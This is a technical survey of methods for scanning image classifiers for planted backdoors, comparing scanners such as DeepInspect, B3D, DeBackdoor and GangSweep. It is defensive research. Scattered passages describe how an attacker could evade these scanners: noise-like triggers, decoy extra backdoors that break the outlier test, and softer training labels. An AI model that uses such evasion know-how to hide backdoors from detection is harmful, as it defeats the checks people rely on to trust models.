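Sun and Kolter provide stronger evidence that noise acts as a filter. Their method, SmoothInv, takes a single clean image, averages a classifier's predictions over 40 noisy copies of it, and searches for a small change that raises the average for the target class. On four classifiers with patch triggers, the resulting changes worked on 88.0% to 99.5% of images, compared with 36.0% to 84.9% without noise. Averaging over many copies is likely to be more effective than DISTIL's single random draw per step.

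Sun and Kolter also tried removing the noise with a diffusion model before running the classifier, which lowered the success rate on all four classifiers. For the noise patch, the diffusion model erased the trigger completely, even at the lowest noise level. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv found changes that worked on 64.8% or 91.2% of images, depending on how large a change it allowed. So an image prior can remove the trigger along with the adversarial perturbations. An attacker who expects a scanner like DISTIL could therefore choose a trigger that looks like noise.

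**Transfer between images.** The table doesn't test this premise, because every version uses the same kind of score. Sun and Kolter's results support it for patches. They computed a change to move one image into a chosen class, then applied it to other images. It worked on many of them when the chosen class was the backdoor's target, but on hardly any when it was an ordinary class. But the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in clean classifiers also transfer. Mirzaei and colleagues accept that clean classifiers learn shortcuts too, but expect them to be weaker.

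Mirzaei and colleagues chose the noise strength and the confidence threshold using classifiers from TrojAI's training data. Replacing these settings with fixed values of 0.3 and 0.95 lowered the result by 2.5 to 7.1 points, more than removing the noise in every round did. A defender who has a single suspicious classifier, and no similar ones with known backdoors, would probably get results closer to those with the fixed values.

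### Scanners since DISTIL

At least some newer scanners still search pixels directly. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines classifiers built by adapting CLIP to a new task. For each class, it searches for a single pattern that makes the classifier assign a set of unrelated, unlabelled images to that class, while changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. The success rate is typically high for backdoored classes and near zero for others. The method deals with adversarial perturbations by requiring one very faint pattern to work on many images, and it does not favour any particular appearance for that pattern.

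All the results for DISTIL above come from its developers, and independent tests would be valuable. DISTIL has a version for object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. This version also steers the predicted boxes towards a corner of the image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) could have provided an independent test, but it compares its own scanner only with two other methods.

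### The fast variant

DISTIL runs at least once for every ordered pair of classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs and 4,500 diffusion steps, and 130 classes, the most in round 11, give 16,770 pairs and 838,500 steps. Each step requires running the diffusion model and computing a gradient from the classifier. A scan in round 11 took 14.4 hours on average.

The fast variant checks only one source class for each target. It computes the average features of every class in the classifier's second-to-last layer and picks the class whose average differs most in direction from the target's. The reasoning is that a pattern that can turn such a dissimilar class into the target must exploit an especially strong shortcut. This reduces the number of pairs from 16,770 to 130, and the average scan time in round 11 to 0.2 hours. However, computing the average features would normally require some images of every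 class, which a defender without data doesn't have.

The fast variant scored 2.3 to 5.6 points lower than the default version, which also runs without clean images, and 3.7 to 8.5 points lower than the best version, which uses them. Mirzaei and colleagues nevertheless write that the fast variant keeps the same detection power. For a large classifier, the gain in speed may still justify the loss.

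The fast variant's smallest loss was in round 4, from 84.6% to 82.3%. This is surprising because the triggers in round 4 work on only one source class, and the fast variant will usually check a different one. One round 4 classifier that Sun and Kolter examined has 38 classes, so if the attacker picks the source class at random, the fast variant has a 1 in 37 chance of checking the right pair. The scanner may be finding patterns that also activate the backdoor from other source classes, or it may be responding to a side effect of the attack instead of the planted trigger.

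### One pattern for triggers that change with the image

The same doubt arises with sample-specific triggers. In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, each image has its own trigger, which rarely works on other images, so no single pattern can stand in for them all. DISTIL returns only one fixed pattern for each pair of classes, yet Mirzaei and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.2% for this attack on CIFAR-10, almost as high as the 94.9% for plain BadNets patches.

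DISTIL may have found a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. Abad and colleagues argue that many pixel changes can cause the same shift in the classifier's internal features. If so, a fixed pattern could work on many images without resembling any of the attacker's triggers. Neural Cleanse looks for small masks, so it would tend to miss a pattern that covered the whole image. DISTIL doesn't limit the pattern's size.

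But a pattern of unlimited size could also succeed for reasons unrelated to the trigger. DISTIL adds a complete image to each test picture at full strength, producing something like a double exposure. If the pattern contains features of the target class, even a clean classifier may predict that class. Backdoor training might also make a classifier more likely to assign any unusual image to the target class. TRODO, an earlier scanner by some of the same researchers, uses a related effect. According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, it looks for "blind spots" where a backdoored classifier mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Such side effects could help a scanner detect tampering, but the scanner wouldn't have reconstructed the trigger.

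Two further results show that the patterns are related to the backdoor, but they don't show how. On traffic sign classifiers with the input-aware attack, DISTIL named the correct target class 70% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing among 43 classes. We would expect this if DISTIL had found a working trigger, but also if the classifier tended to assign unusual images to the target class. On CIFAR-10, repair with DISTIL's patterns cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 7.4%. However, in the same experiment, repair with Neural Cleanse's patterns cut WaNet's success rate from 85.7% to 14.3%, even though WaNet's trigger is a warp, which a mask and a pattern can't reproduce. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the attacker's trigger.

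A simple control would be to replace DISTIL's patterns with ordinary photographs of the target class, added at the same strength. If the photographs separated clean from backdoored classifiers almost as well, most of DISTIL's success would come from how it scores patterns, not from the search. A second control would be to apply each recovered pattern to a clean classifier with the same design and training data. If a pattern worked equally well on the clean classifier, it could not depend on the backdoor.

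## Scanning without clean data or gradients

A scanner may need data at some stages but not others. DISTIL can generate a pattern without any images from the defender, but it needs held-out images of the source class to score the pattern. A defender may lack clean images like those in the classifier's training set, or may lack access to the classifier's gradients or even its output probabilities. Papers on scanning tend to treat these two shortages as one. Someone who downloads a network from a repository has full access to it but often no images, while a hospital that pays for an image recognition service may have plenty of images but can only send queries.

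### Which stages need images

Searching for a trigger requires images but hardly any labels. The loss in Neural Cleanse depends only on the candidate class and the classifier's output for the stamped image. Repairing the classifier, however, requires correct labels.

DISTIL needs further images to determine whether a classifier is backdoored, but DeepInspect can do this without any real images by comparing the sizes of the triggers it generates.

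Because its search doesn't need labels, CLIP-Inspector, the 2026 scanner for classifiers adapted from CLIP, can use a set of only about 1,000 unrelated images, which almost any defender can collect. The risk is that an unrelated image doesn't firmly belong to any class, so a small change may be enough to push it into an ordinary one. Limiting changes to 4/255 per pixel makes this less likely, but it also excludes bright patches like the white square on MNIST. To detect such a backdoor, the scanner would have to find a fainter pattern with the same effect.

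### Model inversion

DeepInspect makes its own images. For each class t, it uses gradient descent to find an image x that minimizes

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x),

where f(x; t) is the probability that the classifier assigns to t. AuxInfo is an optional penalty that can express other constraints on the image. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they used one.

They recovered five images per class in their timing runs, or 50 for MNIST and 13,110 for a network with 2,622 classes. Chen's dissertation gives 10,000 images per classifier, which is 200 times as many for MNIST. The published running times for small classifiers may therefore be too low for a full scan. This matters less for the comparison with Neural Cleanse, because both methods' running times include the inversion.

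The first part of the formula rewards confidence, and a classifier can be confident about images that a person wouldn't recognize. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) report in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that this kind of inversion produces colour images that look like noise and have no recognizable content. Even the best repair method they knew of performed poorly on such images. DeepInspect's own results are better. After repair with inverted images, attacks on its five test classifiers succeeded 7.4% to 9.7% of the time, compared with about 3% when clean data was available.

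### Can a synthetic image contain the trigger?

On the backdoored MNIST classifier, a white square in the corner is enough to make the classifier label almost any image a 4 with high confidence. Gradient descent on c(x) might therefore produce the square when it is used to find an image classified as a 4.

This probably wouldn't harm detection much. The affected images would all belong to class 4, and they contribute almost nothing to the search for that class's trigger because the classifier already assigns them to it. But it could ruin the repair, since the defender would be fine-tuning the classifier on images that carry the square and the label 4, which is how the attacker planted the backdoor.

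Chen, Zeng and colleagues studied this problem for newer inversion methods, which search among the outputs of a pretrained GAN. These methods adjust the generator's input z until the classifier assigns the image G(z) to the desired class, and they favour images that the GAN's discriminator rates as real. The group found that when the GAN was trained on clean data, the resulting images contained no triggers. They also proved that a GAN trained to equilibrium on such data can't produce triggered images, because its generator reproduces the training data, which contains no triggers.

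The finding doesn't cover DeepInspect, which adjusts pixels directly. The finding also depends on the trigger being absent from the clean data. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, a GAN trained on ordinary photographs of faces can draw it. Training the GAN also requires clean pictures, so the method replaces one data requirement with another that may be easier to meet.

### Realistic but unstable images

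Synthetic images that look right may still be poor substitutes for clean data. When Chen, Zeng and colleagues repaired a traffic sign classifier with synthetic images of almost perfect visual quality, the attack's average success rate was still more than ten times as high as after repair with clean images.

They trace this partly to instability. The repair method first searches for a pattern that causes errors on all the images, then trains the classifier to resist it. The pattern had a norm of 41.4 on clean images, 35.7 on realistic synthetic images, and 32.2 on images from a simpler GAN. Smaller changes were enough to fool the classifier on synthetic images, so the search could end at an adversarial perturbation instead of the trigger.

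The researchers tried two remedies:

- The first penalizes images for which random noise changes the classifier's output. Raising the weight of this penalty a hundredfold cut the attack's success rate after repair from 27% to 2%, but clean accuracy was only 72% to 82%.
- The second penalizes images for which a small change to the classifier's weights would change the loss. This kept accuracy at 94% to 97%, but the attack still succeeded 37% to 49% of the time.

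Their method, FreD, combines the two. They report that it works about as well as the same number of clean images, and sometimes better.

These experiments measured repair, but instability should also affect detection. If smaller patterns are enough to make the classifier predict ordinary classes, the attacker's target class stands out less.

### Is DeepInspect a black-box method?

Chen and colleagues present DeepInspect as a black-box scanner that a third party could run through an API. In their threat model, the defender knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores for any query. They argue that this is enough because recovering triggers requires no information about the model's internals.

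However, three steps of the method need more than the classifier's scores. Model inversion uses gradient descent, so it needs the gradient of f(x; t) with respect to every pixel. Training the generator requires backpropagating the loss through the classifier. Repair changes the classifier's weights, which an API doesn't allow. The paper doesn't describe a way to estimate the gradients from queries.

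By the usual definition, DeepInspect is a white-box scanner that works without clean images, although it has been called black-box. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, point out that "black-box" here means only that the defender has no clean dataset, and that the method still needs gradients. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, likewise object that DeepInspect needs the network's parameters to train its generator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), two of whom had also developed DeepInspect, still call it black-box in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* and criticize only its running time.

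### What a query-only generator would cost

It should be possible to train DeepInspect's generator from scores alone. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the generator's weights w is

∂L/∂w = (∂Δ/∂w)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Δ.

The scanner can compute the first factor exactly because it has full access to its own generator. Only the second factor depends on the classifier, and it has one entry for each value in the trigger Δ. The scanner could estimate these entries by changing one value at a time and observing the loss. This takes 785 queries for an MNIST image (one for each pixel and one for the unchanged image) and 150,529 for a 224×224 colour image.

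A cheaper way is to change all the values at once in k random directions εⱼ, and to weight each direction by how much it raises the loss:

ĝ = (1/kσ) · Σ [L(Δ + σεⱼ) − L(Δ)] · εⱼ.

Here σ is the size of the steps. If d is the number of values in Δ and σ is small, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about

1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/k).

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 a useless one. With 50 directions, the cosine is about 0.24 for MNIST and 0.02 for the large colour image. In a hypothetical training run of 10,000 steps with 32 images each, using 50 directions would take about 16 million queries.

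DeepInspect's autoencoder could reduce the number of queries needed by letting the scanner estimate the gradient for the short embedding instead of every pixel. With an embedding of 100 numbers, the cosine rises to about 0.58. Neither Chen and colleagues nor their critics tried this. The scanners that work from queries search for triggers directly, without a generator.

### B3D

B3D, by Dong and colleagues, minimizes the same objective as Neural Cleanse but uses an evolution strategy. An evolution strategy draws random candidates from a probability distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.

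B3D learns one distribution for the mask and one for the pattern. Each pixel of the mask is 1 with probability q = ½(tanh θ + 1) and 0 otherwise, where θ is a number the scanner adjusts. Each value of the pattern comes from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. If F is the Neural Cleanse loss, including the penalty on the mask, the scanner minimizes its average over these draws,

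J = E[F(m, Δ)].

It can differentiate this average without differentiating the classifier. Let π(m) be the probability of drawing the mask m. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, for any given pattern

∇J = Σ F(m) · ∇π(m) = E[F(m) · ∇log π(m)].

For a single pixel, log π is log q if m = 1 and log(1 − q) if m = 0. The probability q changes with θ at the rate 2q(1 − q). In both cases, the derivative of log π comes out as 2(m − q). The scanner therefore draws k masks and computes

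∂J/∂θ ≈ (1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q).

For example, suppose a pixel has q = 0.3, and the loss averages 2 when the mask includes the pixel and 5 when it doesn't. The estimate then averages

0.3 · 2 · 1.4 − 0.7 · 5 · 0.6 = −1.26.

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises θ, and later masks will include the pixel more often. B3D estimates the gradient for the pattern using the random-direction method from the previous section, but without subtracting the loss at the centre.

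Each step uses 50 draws for the mask and 50 for the pattern, so the scanner evaluates 100 candidates on a batch of images. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and don't report the total number of queries. With 1,000 steps and batches of 32 (again invented numbers), the total would be 3.2 million queries per class.

Tests of the method covered 172 to 200 classifiers per dataset, about three quarters of them backdoored. The triggers were patches of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels, or 15×15 pixels for a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

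| Detection accuracy | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D | 97.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D with synthetic images | 97.5% | 100.0% | 95.5% |

Working without gradients did not reduce accuracy here. On CIFAR-10, B3D wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean classifiers, while Neural Cleanse flagged 8. Dong and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse allows partly transparent masks, so it sometimes finds a faint mask that covers a large area but has a small L1 norm. B3D's masks are binary, which makes this less likely. Since the advantage comes from the form of the mask, a white-box scanner might also benefit from binary masks.

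B3D learns a distribution over triggers, but not the distribution of valid triggers. Like DeepInspect's loss, its objective doesn't reward variety. B3D also draws each pixel independently, so if a square trigger works in either of two corners, it can't cover both positions without also producing masks that contain parts of both squares. When Dong and colleagues tested B3D on a classifier with two triggers for the same class, it recovered only one.

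### B3D without clean images

On CIFAR-10, B3D used all 10,000 test images, so the standard version is poorly suited to a defender with little data. The version with synthetic images needs no clean images, because it starts from random noise and uses the same kind of gradient estimate to change each image until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class.

The synthetic images have to cover every class. If the classifier put most of them in class 7, a tiny pattern would be enough to send nearly all of them there, and the scanner would wrongly flag class 7 as a target. Dong and colleagues therefore made 100 images for each class of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

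Random noise didn't work for the larger ImageNet pictures, so the test used images from BigGAN, a pretrained generator. The best-known version of BigGAN was trained on ImageNet. If the test used that version, it wasn't really free of data.

The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that poor images harm detection less than they harm repair. However, the triggers recovered with synthetic images were less accurate than those recovered with real ones. For one-pixel triggers, the average mask norm was 3.7 with synthetic images and 0.8 with real images.

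A defender with only query access can't repair the classifier, so Dong and colleagues suggest filtering its inputs. They stamp the recovered trigger on each incoming image and compare the classifier's output before and after. The stamp changes the predicted class of a clean image, but it hardly changes the output for an image that already carries the attacker's trigger, so the defender can reject images whose output stays nearly the same. The filter's AUROC was at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

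### When only the label is visible

B3D needs output probabilities, but AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, needs only predicted labels. It examines adversarial perturbations instead of searching for a trigger. AEVA estimates gradients from labels near the boundary between two classes and computes a perturbation that moves an image into the candidate class. For the target class of a backdoored classifier, the perturbation tends to concentrate where the trigger would be, so AEVA records the perturbation's largest value as a share of the total.

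One image isn't enough to detect a backdoor reliably, because about 47% of these peaks for the target class fell within the range found for ordinary classes. AEVA therefore takes the largest peak over several images. If the images were independent, the chance that none of ten would reveal the backdoor would be 0.47¹⁰, or about 0.05%. But the images share a classifier and a trigger, so some backdoors may be hard to find from any image. With 40 clean images per class, Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 86.7% across their tasks, mostly for triggers that cover only a small part of the image.

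### Guessing an approximate trigger

Zhang and colleagues scan for backdoors without optimizing anything. They studied backdoored classifiers from round 3 of TrojAI, where the triggers are coloured polygons or photo filters, and found that a polygon's exact shape, position and rotation hardly mattered. Its size had to be right, but a random colour activated the backdoor in about half the classifiers. The scanner can therefore replace every polygon with a plain square and try only a few sizes and colours.

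1. Pick a random colour and make squares in nine sizes, placed at up to four fixed positions.
2. Stamp each square on the example images of every class and count how many confidently change label.
3. Call the classifier backdoored if the count exceeds a threshold, and otherwise try another colour, up to four in total.
4. If no square works, apply five candidate photo filters to the images and count again.

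One random colour detected 54.14% of the backdoored classifiers. If four colours were independent, together they would detect 1 − 0.4586⁴, or about 96%. Adding colours also produced more false alarms, and accuracy began to fall after the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues report running times but no query counts, though these can be estimated from the procedure. With 25 classes and 20 images per class, the largest numbers in the dataset, the squares take at most 72,000 queries and the filters another 2,500. This is far fewer than the millions that B3D probably needs.

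The scanner reached an AUROC of 0.90 on 288 held-out classifiers, although the paper's abstract gives 0.93. ABS, an older white-box scanner, reached 0.91 on the same classifiers.

The success of such a crude search supports the idea that one backdoor responds to many triggers, since a square in roughly the right colour can activate a backdoor trained with an unknown polygon. But the method depends on knowing what kinds of triggers to expect. Its five filters are the ones TrojAI used, and its square sizes cover the range in the dataset. It would probably miss a warp or an unfamiliar filter.

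### DeBackdoor

Popovic and colleagues also start from a list of trigger types, but they search within each type. For every target class, DeBackdoor looks for the trigger with the highest smoothed success rate,

cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x))),

where b is the number of clean images. For each image x, δ(x) is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, measured with the trigger in place. The constant λ controls the smoothing.

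If λ is 10, a trigger that gives the target class a probability of 1%, against 90% for the leading class, contributes about 0.0001 to the sum. A better trigger that gives the target 40%, against 50% for the leading class, contributes about 0.27. The ordinary success rate is zero for both because neither trigger flips the image.

The search uses simulated annealing. At each step, the scanner makes a random change to the current trigger, such as moving a patch or recolouring one of its pixels. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse trigger, which helps it escape local optima. It accepts worse triggers less and less often as a parameter called the "temperature" falls during the run.

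Each step tests one new trigger on b images, so s steps for each of C classes take about s · b · C queries. The number of queries a scan needs depends mostly on how many numbers describe a trigger. A mask and pattern for a CIFAR-10 image consist of 4,096 numbers, while the largest warp that DeBackdoor considers has a 6×6 control grid with 72. Restricting the search to known trigger types makes it practical without gradients. The minimum number of queries needed is still a research question, and *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) is about the query complexity of recovering a backdoor.

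Popovic and colleagues tested patches and blended overlays on 2,000 classifiers from a public competition. The scanner separated clean from backdoored classifiers perfectly, except for patches on MNIST, where the AUROC was 0.9. Some of those patches measured 10×10 pixels, large enough to redraw part of a digit in a 28×28 image. A search that allows such large patches also finds ones that work on clean classifiers, so the defender has to set a sensible size limit.

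DeBackdoor also reached an AUROC of 1.00 on WaNet, as expected from a search designed around warps. The result for LIRA is more surprising because this attack trains a network to add faint noise that depends on the image, while DeBackdoor looked for one fixed noise pattern. For attacks with a single target class, the best pattern's average cASR was 75.0% to 98.6% on backdoored classifiers and 10.2% to 16.0% on clean ones. A backdoor trained with changing triggers can therefore also respond to a fixed one. These results include clean classifiers for comparison, unlike DISTIL's results on input-aware triggers, which are a different attack from LIRA.

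The perfect AUROC means some threshold separates the two groups, but the defender still has to find it. Popovic and colleagues' standard threshold of 95% would miss many LIRA classifiers on CIFAR-10, where the average was 75.0%.

Popovic and colleagues also compared their scanner with B3D and AEVA. On WaNet, AEVA was close to guessing, and B3D did better than chance only on MNIST, which is unsurprising because both methods search for patches. They partly credit their smoothed objective for the scanner's advantage. That makes sense for AEVA, which uses only labels, but B3D's cross-entropy loss is already smooth, so the advantage over B3D more likely comes from the choice of trigger types and the annealing.

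### Requirements compared

| Method | Images the defender must supply | Gradients | Scores | Assumption about the trigger's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images | Yes | Yes | Small |
| MESA | Clean images | Yes | Yes | Approximate size known |
| DeepInspect | None | Yes | Yes | Small, with a chosen threshold |
| GangSweep | Clean images | Yes | Yes | None fixed in advance |
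| BTI-DBF | Clean, labelled images | Yes | Yes | Limit on the total change |
| DISTIL | None for the search, source-class images for the verdict | Yes | Yes | None |
| CLIP-Inspector | About 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images | Yes | Yes | At most 4/255 per pixel |
| B3D | Clean images | No | Yes | Small |
| B3D with synthetic images | None, or a pretrained generator for large images | No | Yes | Small |
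| AEVA | 40 clean images per class | No | No | Small |
| Trigger approximation | 10 or 20 example images per class | No | Yes | List of candidate sizes |
| DeBackdoor | A small set of clean images | No | Yes | Upper limit for patches |

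## How generated triggers are turned into a verdict

Once a scanner has candidate triggers for every class, it computes an anomaly score from them and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the classifier has a backdoor. DeepInspect scores triggers by size, GangSweep by how consistently they act on different images, MESA by their success rate, and DISTIL by how well they transfer to held-out images. Each score relies on the assumption that a planted trigger differs from an ordinary adversarial perturbation in that respect.

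### Unusually small triggers

DeepInspect reports a class as the attacker's target if its trigger is much smaller than those of the other classes.

Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to judge whether a trigger is much smaller than the others. The MAD is the median distance between each trigger's size and the median size. One extreme value barely changes the MAD, but would inflate the standard deviation. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation.

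Chen and colleagues use a variant that ignores every size above the median. If m is the median size and s is a size below it, the deviation factor is

df(s) = (m − s) / (1.4826 · MAD_left),

where MAD_left is the median of the distances m − s over the sizes below m. The scanner flags a class if its factor exceeds 2.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes whose triggers have sizes 12, 41, 44, 46, 48, 52, 53, 55, 58 and 60. The median is 50. The five sizes below it lie 38, 9, 6, 4 and 2 away, so MAD_left is 6. The smallest trigger has a factor of 38/(1.4826 × 6), or about 4.3, and the scanner flags its class. The next smallest has a factor of about 1.0.

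The ordinary MAD would give the smallest trigger a similar factor, about 4.7. The two versions differ more when the sizes are skewed, and Real Statistics' *Double MAD* recommends computing separate deviations below and above the median in that case. If the four largest triggers had sizes 65, 80, 100 and 130, the ordinary MAD would more than double and the factor would drop to 2.1, while the left-hand version would still give 4.3.

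Chen and colleagues use the hinge loss from training, max(0, ‖Δ‖₁ − τ), as the trigger size in this formula, where τ is the defender's limit on ‖Δ‖₁. Subtracting τ from every size would not change the factor, but the loss also counts any trigger smaller than τ as zero. With τ at 16, the factor in the example falls from 4.3 to 3.8. With τ at 40, the small trigger counts as 0 and the median as 10, so the factor is only 1.1. In this example, the test misses the backdoor for any τ above about 32. A defender therefore has to choose τ well below the size of an ordinary class's trigger before knowing that size.

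### Several target classes

If the attacker had planted three backdoors with different targets, 41 and 44 might become 14 and 15. The median is still 50, but the distances below it are now 38, 36, 35, 4 and 2, so MAD_left rises to 35. The factor for the smallest trigger falls to 38/(1.4826 × 35), or about 0.7, so the scanner flags none of the three tiny triggers.

This happens because MAD_left is the distance from the median to the first quartile, the value that separates the lowest quarter of the sizes from the rest. Once target classes make up more than a quarter of all classes, the first quartile is the size of a planted trigger. Lancaster University's *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes the same weakness in the interquartile range, another measure of spread, which tolerates only about 25% bad values if they all lie on one side. The ordinary MAD tolerates more. For the ten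 sizes with three targets, the smallest trigger has a factor of 3.9 under the ordinary MAD and is detected.

An attacker who knew the formula could exploit this by planting extra backdoors as decoys. This is practical only against classifiers with few classes, because defeating the test takes three small triggers with 10 classes, 11 with 43 classes, and about 250 with 1,000 classes.

Chen and colleagues tested a related attack on MNIST. They stamped the same 4×4 square on every poisoned image and gave each image a random label from a set of three, five or seven target classes. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but not with seven.

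The detections are surprising because three targets out of ten is already more than a quarter. For a factor above 2, the smallest trigger has to lie about three times as far below the median as the third smallest does. This is impossible with three or five equally small target triggers, so the recovered sizes must have been very unequal. The attack may explain this. With three targets, the square alone produces each target label only about a third of the time. To get one particular label reliably, the generator has to add something to the square, and some labels may need a larger addition than others.

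That would also explain the failure with seven targets better than the outlier test does. Chen and colleagues mention similar results on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. It would take 11 targets to make the formula fail there, so if DeepInspect also missed the seven-target backdoor on GTSRB, the target triggers probably weren't small. They propose changing the trigger loss to accept any of several target classes. This should help the generator recover the bare square, but all the target classes would then have equally small triggers, and the outlier test could fail for the reason above.

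### The cost of testing many classes

Chen and colleagues describe the threshold of 2 as a 5% significance level, assuming that trigger sizes follow a normal distribution. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, but that figure includes both tails, and the left tail alone contains 2.3%.

That is the probability for one class, and the scanner tests all of them. If the sizes were independent and normal, the probability that a clean classifier with n classes has at least one outlier would be

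1 − (1 − 0.0228)ⁿ.

The calculated chance of flagging at least one class in a clean classifier is about 21% with 10 classes and 63% with 43. With 1,000 classes, the scanner should find about 23 outliers in a clean classifier. The real rate could be higher for classifiers with few classes, because with ten classes MAD_left is computed from only five distances and can be very small by chance.

The following table compares these expectations with the deviation factors Chen and colleagues report. The fifth column gives the largest factor that a clean classifier would typically show under the normal assumption. The last column gives the threshold that would keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

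| Network | Classes | Factor with the backdoor | Factor after repair | Typical largest factor if normal | Threshold for 5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3.59 | 1.56 | 1.5 | 2.57 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 3.15 | 1.42 | 2.1 | 3.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 3.82 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.88 |
| Face recognition, square trigger | 2,622 | 6.91 | 1.79 | 3.5 | 4.11 |
| Face recognition, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 6.68 | 1.82 | 3.5 | 4.11 |

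All five backdoored networks have factors above 2, ranging from 3.15 to 6.91. With the stricter thresholds, DeepInspect would still clearly detect the backdoors in the two face recognition networks and the MNIST network, but it would only narrowly detect the one in the GTSRB network and would just miss the one in ResNet-18.

The assumption of a normal distribution looks wrong. Chen and colleagues report no false positives, and every clean network in their experiment had a factor below 2. If the distribution were normal, 1,000 classes would almost certainly include at least one outlier. The repaired networks show the same pattern, unless the paper's table gives the factor only for the former target class.

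The hinge loss may explain this. Training stops rewarding smaller triggers once they are below τ, so the sizes for ordinary classes may collect near τ without the long left tail of a normal distribution. The threshold of 2 may then work well in practice, but it doesn't correspond to a significance level of 5% or any other known value.

The experiment is also too small to establish a low false positive rate. It included at most five clean networks, and even if all five passed, the actual rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence. Each reported factor is an average over ten runs, so single runs on a clean network may have exceeded the threshold of 2, as they probably did in Zheng and colleagues' tests with the same threshold.

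### Consistency and shifts in the logits

GangSweep's first test is a score that Zhu and colleagues call persistence. It is the probability

P( f(x + G(x_c)) = t ),

where G(x_c) is the perturbation generated for one image and x is another image of the same source class. For the white square on MNIST, this means taking the perturbation that turns one 7 into a 4 and adding it to other 7s. If persistence is below 90% for every class, the scanner calls the classifier clean.

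Three ordinary classes passed this test along with the target on CIFAR-10, so the scanner uses persistence only as a first filter and then examines the logits. If φ(x) is the list of logits for a clean image x, and x′ is the same image with its perturbation, the scanner computes

V = var(φ(x′) − φ(x))

and

D = max φ(x′) − max φ(x).

V is small if the perturbation changes the logits in the same way on every image. D measures how much higher the top logit is than before the perturbation. Suppose a clean image of a 7 has a top logit of 10. A planted trigger might give class 4 a logit of 16, for a D of 6. An adversarial perturbation might lower the logit for class 7 to 6 and raise the one for class 4 to just above 6, for a D of about −4. GangSweep's training loss encourages this difference because it stops rewarding confidence once the target class wins.

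The unstated assumption is that the classifier is unusually confident when an image contains the trigger. An attacker could probably weaken this signal by training the backdoor with softer labels, such as a 70% probability for the target class instead of 100%.

The scanner converts both numbers to z-scores with the ordinary MAD. If u is the value for one class and ũ is the median over all classes, then

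Z = (u − ũ) / (1.4826 · median|u − ũ|).

The anomaly index is the average of the two z-scores,

AI = (Z_V + Z_D) / 2,

and the scanner flags a class with an index above 2.

As written, this average makes backdoors harder to detect. A target class should have a small V, which makes Z_V negative, and a large D, which makes Z_D positive. If Z_V is −3 and Z_D is 5, the index is 1 and the scanner misses the backdoor. Reversing the sign of Z_V raises the index to 4. Zhu and colleagues say they look for a small V and a large D, so they presumably reverse the sign, but their formula and pseudocode omit this step.

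In practice the sign hardly matters, because V contributes so little. Zhu and colleagues report the score from D alone and the combined index for three classifiers. Doubling the index and subtracting the D score gives the contribution of V:

| Classifier | D alone | Combined index | Implied score from V |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset, one trigger | 8.10 | 4.39 | 0.68 |
| GTSRB, two triggers | 7.47 | 3.63 | −0.21 |
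| CIFAR-10, four triggers | 4.37 | 2.27 | 0.17 |

The ImageNet value of 8.10 is less certain than the others because D flagged two classes there, and the value may belong to the wrong one. V alone didn't identify the target class of any of the three classifiers. On GTSRB it flagged class 38, but the target was 37.

If V contributes almost nothing, averaging it with D roughly halves the score, so an index of 2 requires a D score of about 4. This stricter requirement may reduce false alarms. For a clean classifier with independent, normal scores, the chance that the average of two z-scores exceeds 2 for at least one class is about 2% with 10 classes and 10% with 43, compared with 21% and 63% for DeepInspect, which also uses a threshold of 2.

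The margins depend strongly on the trigger. These are the anomaly indices for a Firefox logo on GTSRB, either pasted at different sizes or spread over the whole image at different transparencies:

| Size in pixels | Index | Transparency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 8.66 | 0.1 | 8.47 |
| 8×8 | 5.91 | 0.2 | 6.75 |
| 12×12 | 8.47 | 0.4 | 3.35 |
| 16×16 | 2.55 | 0.6 | 2.10 |

GangSweep named the right class in all eight tests. The index varies a good deal for reasons other than size, since the 12×12 logo scored higher than the 8×8 one. Given this variation, 2.55 and 2.10 are narrow margins. Zhu and colleagues report averaging their detection results over ten runs, so the scanner may well have missed the backdoor in some of the runs with the faintest overlay.

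### Success rate at a fixed size

MESA uses the simplest score, the average success rate of the triggers from a class's generator:

S(t) = E[F_t(G_t(z))].

Here F_t(x) is the share of images that the classifier assigns to class t when trigger x is applied, and the average is over the noise z. Qiao and colleagues computed this score for all ten classes of their 51 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a success threshold of 0.8 in training. The score was at least 94.3% for the target class and at most 5.8% for any other class. They let the defender choose the detection threshold, and any value between 6% and 94% would have separated the target class from the others on these classifiers.

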